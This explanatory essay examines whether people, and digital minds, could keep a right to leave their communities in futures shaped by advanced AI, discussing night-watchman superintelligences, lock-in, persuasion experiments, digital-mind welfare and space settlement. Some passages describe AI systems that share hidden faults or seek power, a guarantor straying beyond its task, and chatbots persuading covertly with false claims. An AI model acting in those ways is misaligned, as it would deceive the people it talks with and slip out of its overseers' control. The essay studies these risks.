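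The complaint about definitions is justified. AI Futures Project concedes that finding the exact limits of the rules "might take non-trivial reflection by advanced ASI", meaning artificial superintelligence. It is unclear which experiences count as bad, and whether a bad experience is acceptable if a very good life depends on it. A monk's fast, a soldier's training and a painful medical treatment all involve suffering chosen for a reason. A comment under *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* suggests that the scenario's universal rights might also forbid people to force their own aims on their offspring, which on a broad reading would cover much ordinary religious upbringing.

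An enforcer that interprets such words has far more power than one that only applies them. AI Futures Project thinks that AIs might eventually be good enough at philosophy to resolve nearly all these questions, and that people should then rely on them. It also accepts that this may be very difficult to achieve and may not happen by default.

Enforcing an exit right requires fewer definitions than banning oppressive practices. If a monk, asked in private, would rather stay, the guarantor doesn't have to decide whether his fast is torture. It does have to find out reliably what he wants and recognise when he is being forced. Mistakes are also easier to correct under an exit right, because someone who leaves by mistake can usually go home, while a mistaken ban takes the practice away from everyone who valued it.

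But interviews protect only those who can answer, which excludes babies and animals. A ruler could also create a digital mind, make it suffer and delete it within a second, before anyone could interview it. The only protection available to these groups is a ban on cruelty, even if cruelty is roughly defined. The ban could be limited to clear cases, which would be easier if adults who could leave did not depend on it. People who disagree about whether a strict convent is cruel might still agree to forbid burning a child.

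Parrack suggests defining "catastrophe" and "tyranny" loosely enough for later generations to amend the definitions. The definition of tyranny could include closing a border, which would add an exit right to the code without a separate rule, though a future majority could remove it.

### Who would limit the nightwatchman

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an earlier proposal by an AI alignment researcher, sketches how people might try to control such an AI on Earth. It imagines that the United States and China agree to build one together. The AI would stop invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the creation of rival superintelligences, but leave ordinary murders to the police. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would tell Russia that the attack could not succeed, and if necessary destroy the weapons without hurting anyone.

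The researcher suggests having one system decide what to do, a second check that the decision falls within the agreed task, and a third act. Alternatively, each side could build its own system, with the Chinese one overseeing the United States and its allies and the American one overseeing everyone else. Either arrangement could apply to exit. For example, the system that conducted the interviews would have no weapons, and the system that could open a gate would be unable to close it.

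Dividing enforcement among several AI systems helps only if they do not fail together. Three copies of the same model might share a hidden fault or a tendency to seek power, and the others would then approve whatever the first decided. An American and a Chinese system could instead deadlock. The proposal leaves open what happens if one tries to prevent an invasion of Taiwan and the other tries to stop that intervention.

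Getting the major powers to agree may also require concessions, and the researcher reluctantly accepts that China might demand an exception for Taiwan. Governments would demand many more exceptions to an exit right. A government that now bans engineers and dissidents from travelling would ask to keep those bans, which would deny the right to the people whose departure matters most to it.

One reader of the proposal asked who could intervene if a state became brutal towards its own citizens, or if a persecuted region tried to secede. Keeping the peace between states would not solve this problem and might make it worse, since the AI would protect the brutal state from invasion. The researcher does want the night watchman to prevent "entrenched, AI-enforced authoritarianism", but does not say how it would recognise such a regime or what it would do about one.

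Another reader found a global monopoly on force alarmingly close to global authoritarianism, and proposed several night watchmen with separate territories and free movement between them, so that people could leave a bad watchman as well as a bad ruler. This is an attractive answer to the original dilemma, but someone still has to stop a watchman from closing its own territory. If the other watchmen can force it open, they jointly hold supreme power; otherwise, the people inside depend on its good behaviour.

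A reader pointed out that an AI has one advantage over human inspectors, which is that people could erase its memory of everything but its report. A human who searches a house for weapons cannot forget whatever else was there. In enforcing exit, an AI interviewer could pass on a name and a request for transport and keep nothing else. Another reader replied that people should not by default trust a promise to search only for weapons, and that a power to search, once established, tempts its holders to use it for other purposes, but thought a sufficiently transparent AI might ease the problem.

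Forethought wants people to settle the code, and who writes it, only after careful reflection, even if that means delaying the probes' departure. Goldstein and Salib distrust such plans, arguing that the "long reflection", a proposed period in which humanity works out its values before taking irreversible steps, sounds liberal but risks becoming illiberal in practice. The delay would itself restrict exit, since anyone who wanted to found a community around another star would have to wait for permission. But if the probes left before the code was settled, some settlers' descendants might never have a guarantor.

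### How long an AI guarantor could last

Treaties decay because people die, change their minds or lose power. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI could remove these causes of change. An institution run by AI systems could store an exact description of its goals, or complete copies of the minds that first held them. In a new situation, it could consult an unaltered copy about what those goals required. If it were also more powerful than any rival, nobody inside its territory could overthrow it.

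An institution can protect its rules from accidental change by storing several digital copies. Suppose it keeps three copies of a rule, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of damage in a given year. If it compares them every year and repairs any that differs from the majority, the chance that most copies are damaged in the same year is about 3 in a million. With five copies it is about 1 in 100 million, and adding more soon makes accidental change almost impossible. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concluded that such institutions could pursue their aims for millions and plausibly trillions of years, provided that their builders could align AI with those aims and that nothing from outside, such as an alien civilisation, disrupted them.

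A durable nightwatchman is the most promising guarantor considered so far for a person born into a closed community a million years from now, since no treaty could promise to protect her. But the argument for its durability applies to any goal, so a nightwatchman with no duty to let her out would last just as long. A mistake in the first code would last too. If that code counted only biological humans as people, captive digital minds might have no right to leave for as long as the nightwatchmen survived.

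The proposal for a US–Chinese night watchman uses an example to show why early decisions deserve suspicion. If England had signed a treaty in 1700 giving the other great powers all of Canada in return for the Milky Way outside Earth, nobody would feel bound by it today, because the rulers of 1700 could not speak for later generations and did not know what they were giving away. People writing a code for space would be in much the same position. Amendments would let their successors correct the code, but would also let a majority take the right to leave away from the few who needed it.

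*AI 2040* aims to get the benefits of permanence while keeping most decisions open. Astral Codex Ten explains that people would eventually hand AIs the "sovereignty layer" of government, while human leaders, elected or not, would keep the "policy layer". A president would still make everyday decisions, but if someone attempted a coup and ordered a nuclear attack, the AI in control of the missiles would refuse. The sovereignty layer could also protect exit. An AI that controlled the automated guards at a border could refuse to use them against people who wanted to leave. It wouldn't need an army to invade the community, but a ruler could still use human guards instead.

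### What anyone could prove about it

All of this depends on knowing that the AI will do its job and nothing else. Forethought would not trust any present government with such surveillance, because tools for catching terrorists can also find dissidents. It expects that people will eventually be able to build provably secure AI systems with precisely specified tasks.

The existing technique closest to this is formal verification. Engineers state exactly what a program must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the program always does it. Such a proof can show, for example, that no input up to a set size will make a program crash with a memory error, such as reading data from the wrong place. The work has been extremely slow (verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years), but AI is now making it much faster.

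A guarantor would need a proof of something like "this system uses force only to free people who want to leave." Unlike a memory error, "force" and "want" have no exact definitions. A proof checker can settle whether a memory error is possible without any information about the world outside the program, but the guarantor would learn about that world through cameras and conversations, and some people would try to deceive it. A proof about its software would not show that it had correctly understood the people it dealt with.

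Modern AI widens the gap because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training, not from instructions an engineer can read. A reader of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* argued that every attempt to build intelligence from clear-cut rules has failed, and that working systems can offer only a probability of doing what people want. Parrack is more hopeful and imagines a guarantor made partly of narrow programs and partly of intelligent components that people could prove safe.

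Engineers could already try to prove that the simpler parts of an exit system work as intended. They might prove that the software always opens a gate when it receives a valid request, that it accepts a rule change only with the required signatures, or that it deletes each interview on time. Such proofs would stop a ruler from quietly altering the software, but they would not show that the AI deciding which requests were valid was honest, or that it would stay within its task once it was more powerful than everyone it protected.

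Forethought's support for the scheme depends on strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. Without them, it would probably oppose the scheme.

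## Whether people can be shaped never to want to leave

Even if a guarantor of exit rights questioned everyone in private and acted on every answer, it would free only the people who said they wanted to leave. People often stop wanting what they cannot have. Rulers could use AI to encourage this, or could create digital minds that are content from the start, and might then allow everyone to leave without losing anyone.

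### Wants that shrink to fit

In La Fontaine's fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes that he cannot reach and declares them too green to eat. The social theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, wants that people have adjusted to fit what is available. He asked why a society should judge fairness by whether people get what they want if their circumstances have shaped those wants. The fox dislikes the grapes only because he expects never to have them, so his dislike cannot justify keeping them from him. Someone who counted only satisfied wants would see no harm in doing so.

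LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, a textbook chapter by the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, describes how later writers developed the idea. The economist Amartya Sen noted that people who are hungry, ill and without shelter can still be happy if they have learned to take pleasure in "small mercies". The philosopher Serene Khader calls a preference adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions bad for her flourishing, and probably would not have formed in better ones.

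Elster looks only at how a want came about. An archipelago that used his definition would not need a theory of the good life, but someone would have to reconstruct mental processes that happened years ago and that the person mostly didn't notice. Khader's definition is easier to apply to a stranger, but it requires the kind of shared standard that supporters of an archipelago hoped to avoid. She keeps that standard vague and basic because cultures agree more about the basics than about whole ways of life.

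It is unclear how common such preferences are. Tania Burchardt studied a large group of British people born in 1970 and found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether those who could stay in full-time education at sixteen chose to do so. David Clark, looking at research on poorer countries, found only limited support for the idea that people adapt to hardship.

Outsiders can also see adaptation where there is none. A mother may say she does not want to leave because she knows she would lose her children, and an interviewer who blames her upbringing has missed that obstacle. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. A dancer who gives up hope of joining a great company and comes to love teaching has adapted to what was available, but she does not need rescuing. Kukathas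 could defend his fisherman's preferences in the same way.

### An open gate that nobody uses

The simple model of the floor assumes that people judge life elsewhere correctly. Suppose life elsewhere would be worth 60 to a woman and leaving would subtract 15, so her floor should be 45. If she has come to believe that life elsewhere is worth only 25, she will put up with anything above 10. Her floor has fallen as far as it did behind the wall, but a guarantor inspecting the border would find nothing wrong.

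Meliha hated her community's customs and stayed because she had never heard of anywhere better, so one honest conversation might have freed her. A woman with adapted wants, by contrast, can hear all about other places and sincerely reply that they are not for her. A floor that works only on request does not protect her, because she does not ask. She also puts no pressure on her rulers to treat other people better.

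An effective guarantor could even make the problem worse. Once it stops rulers from walling people in, rulers who are losing people can keep them only by treating them better or by changing what they want. If decent housing costs a ruler 1,000 a year per resident and an AI tutor that praises the existing housing costs 20, the ruler will be tempted to choose the tutor. How serious this risk is depends on how well the tutor would work.

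### What experiments on AI persuasion have found

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments on 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The discussions typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell people whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

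The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. They gave about 21 pence more than the control group after talking to an AI, and about 7 pence more after talking to a professional fundraiser.

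AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people mostly could not tell them apart.

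When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 per cent of a conversation's effect remained after one month.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage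 point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracies, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no evidence that AI's success at persuading people in studies has carried over to the real world. These findings are reassuring for people who can end the conversation, but a ruler can force people to listen, for example by giving every child an AI teacher or by requiring a weekly conversation in return for housing.

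### A lifetime inside one information system

None of these experiments shows what would happen to someone who grew up with such a teacher. The participants were adults who already had opinions, and each experiment was an attempt to change their minds about one policy or cause. Afterwards they went back to friends, newspapers and websites that disagreed with one another, which may be why so much of the effect faded. In a closed community, everything a person heard after the conversation might repeat the same message.

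Extrapolating from the numbers does not settle the matter. Suppose a conversation moves someone by 10 points and 40 per cent of the effect remains after a month. If effects simply add up, monthly conversations would eventually keep her between about 7 and 17 points from where she started, which is a noticeable shift but far from a change of personality. Daily conversations would move her more than 300 points by the same arithmetic, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. Repeated arguments must therefore lose force at some point, but Hackenburg and colleagues do not establish how repetition changes the effect.

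Randomly assigning children to a lifetime of propaganda would be unethical, so the best evidence comes from countries that indoctrinated people without AI. It suggests that indoctrination has limits. After forty years of communist schools and newspapers, East Germans left in huge numbers as soon as they could, and North Koreans still risk their lives to watch foreign films. But those governments broadcast the same message to everyone, and teachers with dozens of pupils had little time for any one pupil's doubts. An AI could answer each doubt patiently and in private on the day it arose. Whether that would succeed where mass propaganda failed is an open question, and rulers could learn the answer before anyone else.

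Rulers may eventually have more direct methods. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, expect neurological technology to allow fairly fine control over what people are motivated to do. Many people would welcome it as a way to break an addiction or keep a promise. But some changes could remove the wish to reverse them. A man who lets his church strengthen his loyalty may afterwards be too loyal to want the change undone, even if he would have refused had he known what it would be like. Bostrom and Shulman also mention pressure from employers and families, and governments that force loyalty on their people.

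### Minds that are content by design

The fox wanted the grapes before he gave up on them, so somebody could have respected that earlier want. A digital mind designed to love its work had no such earlier want. Khader's definition doesn't fit this mind well either. It is hard to say what the mind would have preferred in better conditions, because with different wants it might have been a different mind.

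Bostrom and Shulman do not think it is generally wrong to give an AI specific motivations. They propose that makers design and treat AIs so that any AI able to judge its own creation would probably approve of it. They add that such approval does not excuse creating a mind whose life will probably be wretched. Otherwise a designer could justify creating a mind that suffers by also designing it to approve.

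They also argue that an AI capable of informed consent should not work without giving it, but that consent is not always enough. Suppose an employer offers a wretched job to 1,000 different digital minds, and 999 refuse. The employer then makes 999 copies of the one that accepted. Now 1,000 minds do the job, all agreed to it, and none wants to leave. An exit right would not protect any of them, although almost every mind that had a real choice refused the job.

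Someone could reply that if the copies are happy, it is hard to say who is wronged, and refusing to create them would not give them better lives. This is a strong reply where the contentment is real. It fails where a mind approves of its life without enjoying it, as a soldier may approve of a miserable posting. It also assumes that the makers can tell the difference, and a maker who sells the mind's labour has a financial incentive to believe it is happy.

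In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, a mind that a company builds from scans of thousands of human brains. To make sure she is safe, the company confines her, watches her and modifies her goals. These are ordinary precautions with a machine that might be dangerous, but they would be serious wrongs against a person. Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating such minds until someone finds an ethical way to make them safe, though they do not claim that finding one is impossible.

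### What it would mean for a digital mind to leave

Leaving is also harder to define for a mind that its owner can copy, pause, edit or run in secret. Suppose a digital mind starts wishing it were somewhere else after about a month of dull work. Its owner saves a copy on the first morning and restarts it from that copy every Monday. The mind works for years and truthfully tells any inspector who asks that it is happy to stay. An owner could also pause a mind as soon as it began to ask for release, or edit out its wish to leave.

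Inspectors never meet a mind that runs in secret. Bostrom and Shulman therefore think society will have to monitor even privately owned computers powerful enough to house such minds, much as protective services look for abused children in private homes. They suggest that a digital inspector's source code could be public, so that everyone could check how it worked.

If the inspector does find a mind that wants to leave, exit would most obviously mean moving it to a computer that someone else controls. Bostrom and Shulman see nothing wrong with this if the mind consents, and they think it can count as survival. But the mind may consist largely of software that its maker spent billions to develop, so letting it go could mean giving the maker's most valuable property to a rival. Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting individual AIs' freedom to sell the valuable software inside them, so that companies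 still have a reason to invest. A similar rule could let a mind leave while forbidding its new host to copy it or study how it works.

A halt would be simpler, because the owner stops running the mind and no other community has to take it in. That would protect a mind in torment, but a person whose only way out of a bad community was death would hardly say they had a right to exit. Saving the mind's final state would make a halt less drastic, since somebody could restart it later in better conditions. Bostrom and Shulman recommend storing the most advanced current AIs for this sort of reason, and suggest that a storage budget of about 0.1 per cent of their running costs might be reasonable.

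Neither a transfer nor a stored copy is worth much unless somebody pays to run the mind. Computing power is to a digital mind roughly what food and land are to a human, so an effective exit right would have to include some claim to it. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, want the law to let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue. They imagine AIs receiving computing power as payment from humans for work such as finding a cure for a cancer. Their aim is to prevent a war between humans and AIs. They argue that a bare right not to be shut down would do little to prevent one, because humans could not credibly promise to keep respecting it, while trade gives both sides a reason to keep the peace.

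The same reasoning suggests that a digital mind with savings could leave more reliably than one with only a legal right to go. But a mind that nobody wants to hire could not save anything, and would need a guaranteed minimum. As with shares of the world's AI wealth, a mind and its copies would have to count as one claimant.

In 2025 Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 a very limited form of exit, a tool for ending a conversation. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) describes this as a measure for the model's welfare. Nobody knows whether such models have interests that matter morally. If they do, the paper argues, it is important to learn what they prefer, and a way to leave extends the ordinary idea of consent to them. Without one, a model has to keep answering a user who abuses it.

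Anthropic's instructions let the model end a conversation only as a last resort. The model must first try many times to redirect the conversation and then give a clear warning, and it may never leave someone who might be at risk of suicide or violence. When the model does leave, it leaves only that conversation. It does not move to another computer, and Anthropic still decides how to train and run it.

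Ensign and colleagues also gave other models ways to leave, and tested them on real conversations between people and older chatbots. The models left between 0.28 and 32 per cent of the time, depending on the model and on how the researchers offered the exit. After correcting for likely errors, the researchers put the real range at 0.06 to 7 per cent. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to interview digital minds, because changing how the interviewer asks can change the answer. More encouragingly, some versions of a model that had lost much of its tendency to refuse requests became more likely to leave without refusing. Removing one sign of discontent may leave others in place, though a determined owner could train those away too.

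### Checking that a choice to stay is free

Regular private interviews by outsiders would protect people who want to leave but are afraid to say so. They would do less for people whose wants have adapted to their circumstances, though interviewers could look for signs of adaptation by comparing groups, as Burchardt did. If most of an island's sons hope to travel and hardly any of its daughters do, upbringing is a likely cause, even if every daughter answers sincerely.

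An enclosed convent could reasonably object that a yearly visit from a stranger intrudes on the seclusion its members chose, and its objection would be stronger if the stranger were an AI. A system that can out-argue champion debaters might talk a contented novice into leaving, and the guarantor would then itself be shaping what people want. Fixed questions and short, slow replies would reduce the danger, since AI lost its advantage over well-prepared debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it in this way. The convent could also ask for a human interviewer who shares its faith but lives elsewhere.

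A rule that people spend time elsewhere before making a lasting commitment would help those who have known only one community. A woman who comes home after a year in another community has a much better idea of what she is giving up. The Amish parents in *Yoder*, who rejected even high school, would surely object to a year in a city. A small farming colony could object that it needs its young adults at harvest. Both could accept the rule more easily if it applied only before an irrevocable vow or a surrender of property, and if the young person could choose a host with a similar way of life. The choice of host also affects how useful the comparison is, since almost any home would look attractive after a lonely year in a slum.

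Guaranteed outside information would help people like Meliha most. It might also undo some deception. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The AI could raise or lower their belief in it, but a later correction reversed the increase. Corrections may therefore undo the effect of a ruler's lies on adults, if the corrections reach them. The experiment can't show whether a correction would work on someone who had heard the lie since childhood.

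People might also be harder to manipulate if they knew what their ruler had told an AI to do. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers told some participants that a chatbot would try to persuade them and showed them its exact instructions. This weakened its influence on all 60 policy issues tested. A warning alone may not be enough. In *Just the Facts* (2026), telling people that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory made no detectable difference.

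Religious communities could object that an outside channel is propaganda for the outside world, especially if the most persuasive AI in the world runs it. A source that only answered questions would threaten them less. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, an AI that waited for the subject to come up hardly changed anyone's mind. So such a source would probably also do little for a woman who had learned not to ask.

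These three safeguards come too late for a mind that is content by design, so some limits would have to apply to its makers. One such limit is Bostrom and Shulman's rule against creating minds that are likely to be miserable. They also suggest letting an earlier saved state of a digital mind see the effects of a change and approve or veto it. That would catch an owner who edited away the wish to leave, but it would also give every past self power over the present one. A community of converts could fairly ask why a mind's earlier, unbelieving self should be able to veto its faith.

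A narrower limit would protect exit more directly. Makers could give a mind whatever tastes they liked, as long as it would still want to leave if somebody treated it badly enough. A monastery could then create a mind that loved prayer and silence, but not one that would want to stay however cruel the abbot became. Inspectors would have to check this by examining the mind's motives, since testing it with real cruelty would defeat the purpose. They would also need to decide what counts as bad treatment, though this is less demanding than developing a theory of the good life.

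Human parents also raise children to be loyal, and the monastery might complain that nobody inspects them. But parents have far less control over the result, and they cannot make a million copies of the most obedient child. The more serious objection comes from communities that fear AI. They may want minds that accept confinement and shutdown however they are treated, because a powerful mind that can want to escape may one day do so by force. These communities would see a mind that never wants to leave as a safety measure, and they could reasonably refuse to house any other kind. They could avoid the conflict by using machines that have no interests of their own, if anyone can learn to identify them.

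## Divided futures in which people cannot leave

Private interviews, outside information and a year spent elsewhere all depend on contact between communities. A divided world could lose that contact and still have many distinct communities. Communities might cut themselves off to protect their cultures. Governments might divide space among themselves and settle beyond one another's reach, or the founders of a refuge might want to keep out all outside influence.

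### Cultures behind walls

*The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (Ramsahoye, 2026) classifies worlds of many communities by their cultural integrity, meaning how well communities pass their way of life on to children and newcomers, and their membrane permeability, meaning how easily people and ideas move between communities. Each variable can be high or low, which gives four outcomes.

| | Borders hard to cross | Borders easy to cross |
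|---|---|---|
| Cultures keep their character | Enclosure: many closed communities, each fixed in its own values | Meta-utopia: many distinct cultures, with people moving among them |
| Cultures lose their character | Collapse: stagnation, with no outside influence to end it | Takeover: one culture replaces all the others |

Supporters of an archipelago want what Nozick called the meta-utopia. Ramsahoye thinks the present world is some way from it, because states restrict movement and have claimed nearly all the land where people could found new societies.

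A takeover could happen in several ways. A set of ideas might spread better than its rivals without anyone planning it. A state that won the race to advanced AI might impose its language and beliefs on everyone else. People might also freely adopt a single vision of the good society and then never discover what other cultures would have found valuable.

A state may start closing itself off to defend against takeover. A government that expects foreign AI systems to send each citizen tailored propaganda may screen every incoming message. It may also stop admitting migrants, because they bring ideas and a few may be foreign agents. Ramsahoye adds that a state could eventually manufacture members who share its values from the start and never wish to leave.

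The propaganda may be less powerful than such a government fears. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert argument from a chatbot barely changed people's political views. But a government can close its borders out of fear alone, or use the fear as an excuse. North Korea made distributing South Korean films punishable by death without needing proof that they would convert its people.

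Isolation can also preserve cruelty. Ramsahoye's example is sati, the burning of Hindu widows, which the British East India Company banned in the territory it ruled. The example supports contact between cultures, but it weakens the case for relying on exit. The widows' protection came from a foreign power that governed India without its people's consent, and a right to leave would have done little for a woman whose family was already preparing to burn her.

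Ramsahoye imagines a future in which every closed community is good and everyone already lives in the one they prefer, and calls even this only moderately good, because nobody can move. The match between people and communities would also not last long. The founders' children would not all share their parents' tastes, and a daughter who would have thrived in another community could not move there.

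### Defences that also trap members

Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote one subsection of Ramsahoye's article, calls the trade-off between protection and openness the symmetry problem. He argues that a community that closes its borders and filters its information to keep its culture from dissolving also traps its members, suppresses dissent and stops learning from other people's moral discoveries, while reopening the borders exposes the culture to takeover.

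A central authority like Alexander's UniGov could impose these defences, but Aggarwal points out that competition could produce them without one. Suppose 90 communities are open and 10 are closed. In each century, an open community has a 20 per cent chance of losing its distinct culture, and a closed one has a 2 per cent chance. After ten centuries, about ten open communities and eight closed ones would still be distinct. After twenty, only about one open community and nearly seven closed ones would be, even though nobody had chosen that outcome.

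The numbers are invented, and real cultures that let people leave can last much longer. The Amish have kept their way of life for about three centuries even though many of their children leave. Whether a community can do this depends partly on how many children its couples raise and how many of those children leave. If a fifth of each generation leaves and no outsiders join, the community keeps its size as long as couples raise an average of 2.5 children. If three-fifths leave, they need five. A culture can therefore survive while letting people leave if most of its children like it, but one that most of them would abandon can survive only by holding people who want to go. Kukathas would let such a culture disappear.

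Aggarwal thinks selective defence is the solution, if there is one, but leaves open whether it will be possible. Ramsahoye's second variable, permeability, combines several kinds of movement, and so makes selective defence look harder than it may be. A convent, for example, can turn away missionaries, films and tourists while letting any nun leave. For an exit right to work, people must be able to leave and must have a little information from outside, such as that other places exist and how to reach one.

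This one-way gate has two weaknesses. People who leave still need somewhere that admits them, and a filter may be unable to separate useful information from what it is meant to block. A message telling young women where else they could live looks much like hostile propaganda to a nervous government, and an AI filter trained to block such propaganda would probably block the message too.

Ramsahoye wants the law to protect freedom of exit and entry, and would allow carefully targeted, non-violent intervention against a regime that uses the principle of non-interference to trap its own people. Ramsahoye also calls for defences that reliably beat any attack from foreign ideas, so that open communities can stay open without an aggressive culture absorbing them. A closed regime could use those defences too. If they worked as well as Ramsahoye hopes, they would stop most non-violent interventions,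 which consist largely of getting ideas across a border.

### A share of space held forever

Space could give people somewhere to go when borders are crowded, but those who travel as a government's subjects would remain under its rule. The investor Peter Thiel, whom Forethought quotes, has written that space offers "a limitless possibility for escape from world politics," which may be true for whoever owns the ships.

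The deal between the United States and China in *AI 2040* would leave both countries' leaders in charge of everyday decisions. Astral Codex Ten predicts that each country with advanced AI would either give the systems its own values or let companies and individuals choose. The AIs would then bargain over any conflicts.

Some people who otherwise like such plans worry that if the great powers divided space in proportion to population and promised not to interfere with one another, an autocracy could hold its share forever. Its ruler, or AI systems carrying out the ruler's wishes, would govern vastly more people than have lived so far, none of whom would have agreed to it. The ruler might treat them well, but they would depend entirely on that continuing, and the other powers would have given up any right to object.

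*AI 2040* gives claims in space to individuals. The worry that people will be unable to leave therefore applies more directly to a cruder bargain in which governments divide space among themselves. But an autocracy could still press its citizens to hand over their claims.

The bargain might also be very unequal. Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses how SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. The country might then try to keep its rivals out of space, and they could respond by jamming or hacking its spacecraft or by attacking launch sites. Because each side could hurt the other, both have a reason to negotiate over space early, when neither knows much about who will live there.

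### Why nobody could come to the rescue

Once settlers are established, distance protects whoever rules them. In *War in space*, Wiblin explains AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of a war between two civilisations that each control a galaxy. Both have reached the limits of technology, and their galaxies are 2.5 million light-years apart, which is close by cosmic standards.

The attacker could fire enormous lasers, which arrive without warning. But the attacker sees each target where it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to get there. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit. Millidge compares attacking small habitats that keep changing course to "trying to punch holes in a fog," because they could be almost anywhere by the time the beam arrives.

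Projectiles can steer as they approach, but defenders would have up to 250,000 years to notice one travelling at 90 per cent of the speed of light, and they would only have to nudge it off course. Invasion ships are a worse option for an attacker because they have to slow down before they arrive, and defenders could see their exhaust for thousands of years. Wiblin concludes that the universe probably ends up as a stable patchwork in which whoever settles a galaxy first keeps it.

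He presents this as mostly good news, since it makes conquest pointless, but rescue would be even harder than conquest. Lasers and projectiles can only destroy, so they would kill the people a rescuer wanted to save. Bringing the captives out would require the invasion fleet, the least promising of the three methods. The rescuers would also have to search for the captives after arriving, because the ruler would have scattered the population among billions of moving habitats.

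Flight would be no easier. Millidge's defenders watch their whole galaxy for objects that are too large or too fast, and a network built to detect invaders could also detect a runaway ship. The ship would start within range of the ruler's lasers, and its exhaust would reveal it as it sped up. A small, slow craft might leave unnoticed, but at a thousandth of the speed of light it would take about 4,000 years to reach a star four light-years away, and that star might belong to the same ruler.

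Captives might still hope that someone would buy their freedom, as West Germany did for East German prisoners. Wiblin notes that an attacker with a specific aim could probably achieve it using fewer resources by negotiating than by fighting. But a buyer has to know that the seller delivered. Forethought describes two traders, one on Earth and one in the Andromeda galaxy, who each promise to run certain minds for the other. If the trader in Andromeda cheats, the one on Earth may keep its side of the bargain for two million years before finding out. Paying a distant ruler to release prisoners would carry the same risk, unless the prisoners themselves reached the buyer.

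This applies to mature civilisations that have prepared for war. A young settlement with a few domes around one star would be far easier to reach, as would anything inside the solar system. The best time to secure a way out is therefore before the settlers complete their defences. A temporary agreement of the kind MacAskill's essay for Forethought recommends would help only if it expired before then.

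The autocracy might change from within. In the forum discussion of AI Futures Project's scenario, one participant doubted that dogmatic settlers would keep the same dogma for more than a few hundred years. Another asked what would stop believers from telling their AI systems to keep them faithful, perhaps at first to show off their devotion and later in imitation of each other. The first participant agreed that some would do this but expected it to be rare. No past religion or empire has stayed the same for thousands of years, which supports the first participant's view, but none had AI assistants to answer every doubt. A community could ask for such assistants without a tyrant forcing it to.

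### A refuge sealed from both sides

Some people may want isolation for good reasons. In *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the user kh argues that anyone who starts "fooming", slang for an AI rapidly improving itself, should make sure that every person now alive can choose to live in a world without artificial general intelligence (AGI).

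That world would occupy its own galaxy. Those who chose it would wake on a planet as much like Earth before AGI as possible, with institutions close to today's. The only AGI there would do nothing but enforce the ban on AGI. Nothing from the rest of the universe could affect the galaxy, and its people should probably be unable to see what happened elsewhere. One way to arrange this is to pick a galaxy so remote that the expansion of the universe prevents light from other civilisations from ever reaching it. The settlers might have to sleep through a very long journey.

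The proposal includes unusually careful safeguards for the decision to go. AI systems must not manipulate people before asking whether they want to go, and should undo any manipulation that has already happened. Ideally, they would consult the person as they were before AGI existed. The refuge would also take very little from everyone else. By kh's estimate, there are about ten reachable galaxies for every living person, and the refuge would use one in total.

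For people alive today, this is a stronger exit right than most in the literature. It provides transport, a destination and protection from pressure, and it lets someone leave a whole civilisation that has become unbearable. The post is mainly a test for people who trust an AI company to let its model improve itself. Kh thinks they should ask whether the resulting AI would keep this one promise over trillions of years. Kh believes it would not, and would rather nobody started the self-improvement.

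People in the refuge could not leave it, however. If its people became fascist, or ran what kh calls "a vast torturing operation", nobody outside would intervene. Each person alive now would have the right to choose the refuge, but their children would never get a similar choice. If lifespans there stayed about the same as today, then within little more than a century no one in the galaxy would have chosen to be there. Anyone born later under a cruel government would be trapped because their ancestors had used their own freedom to leave.

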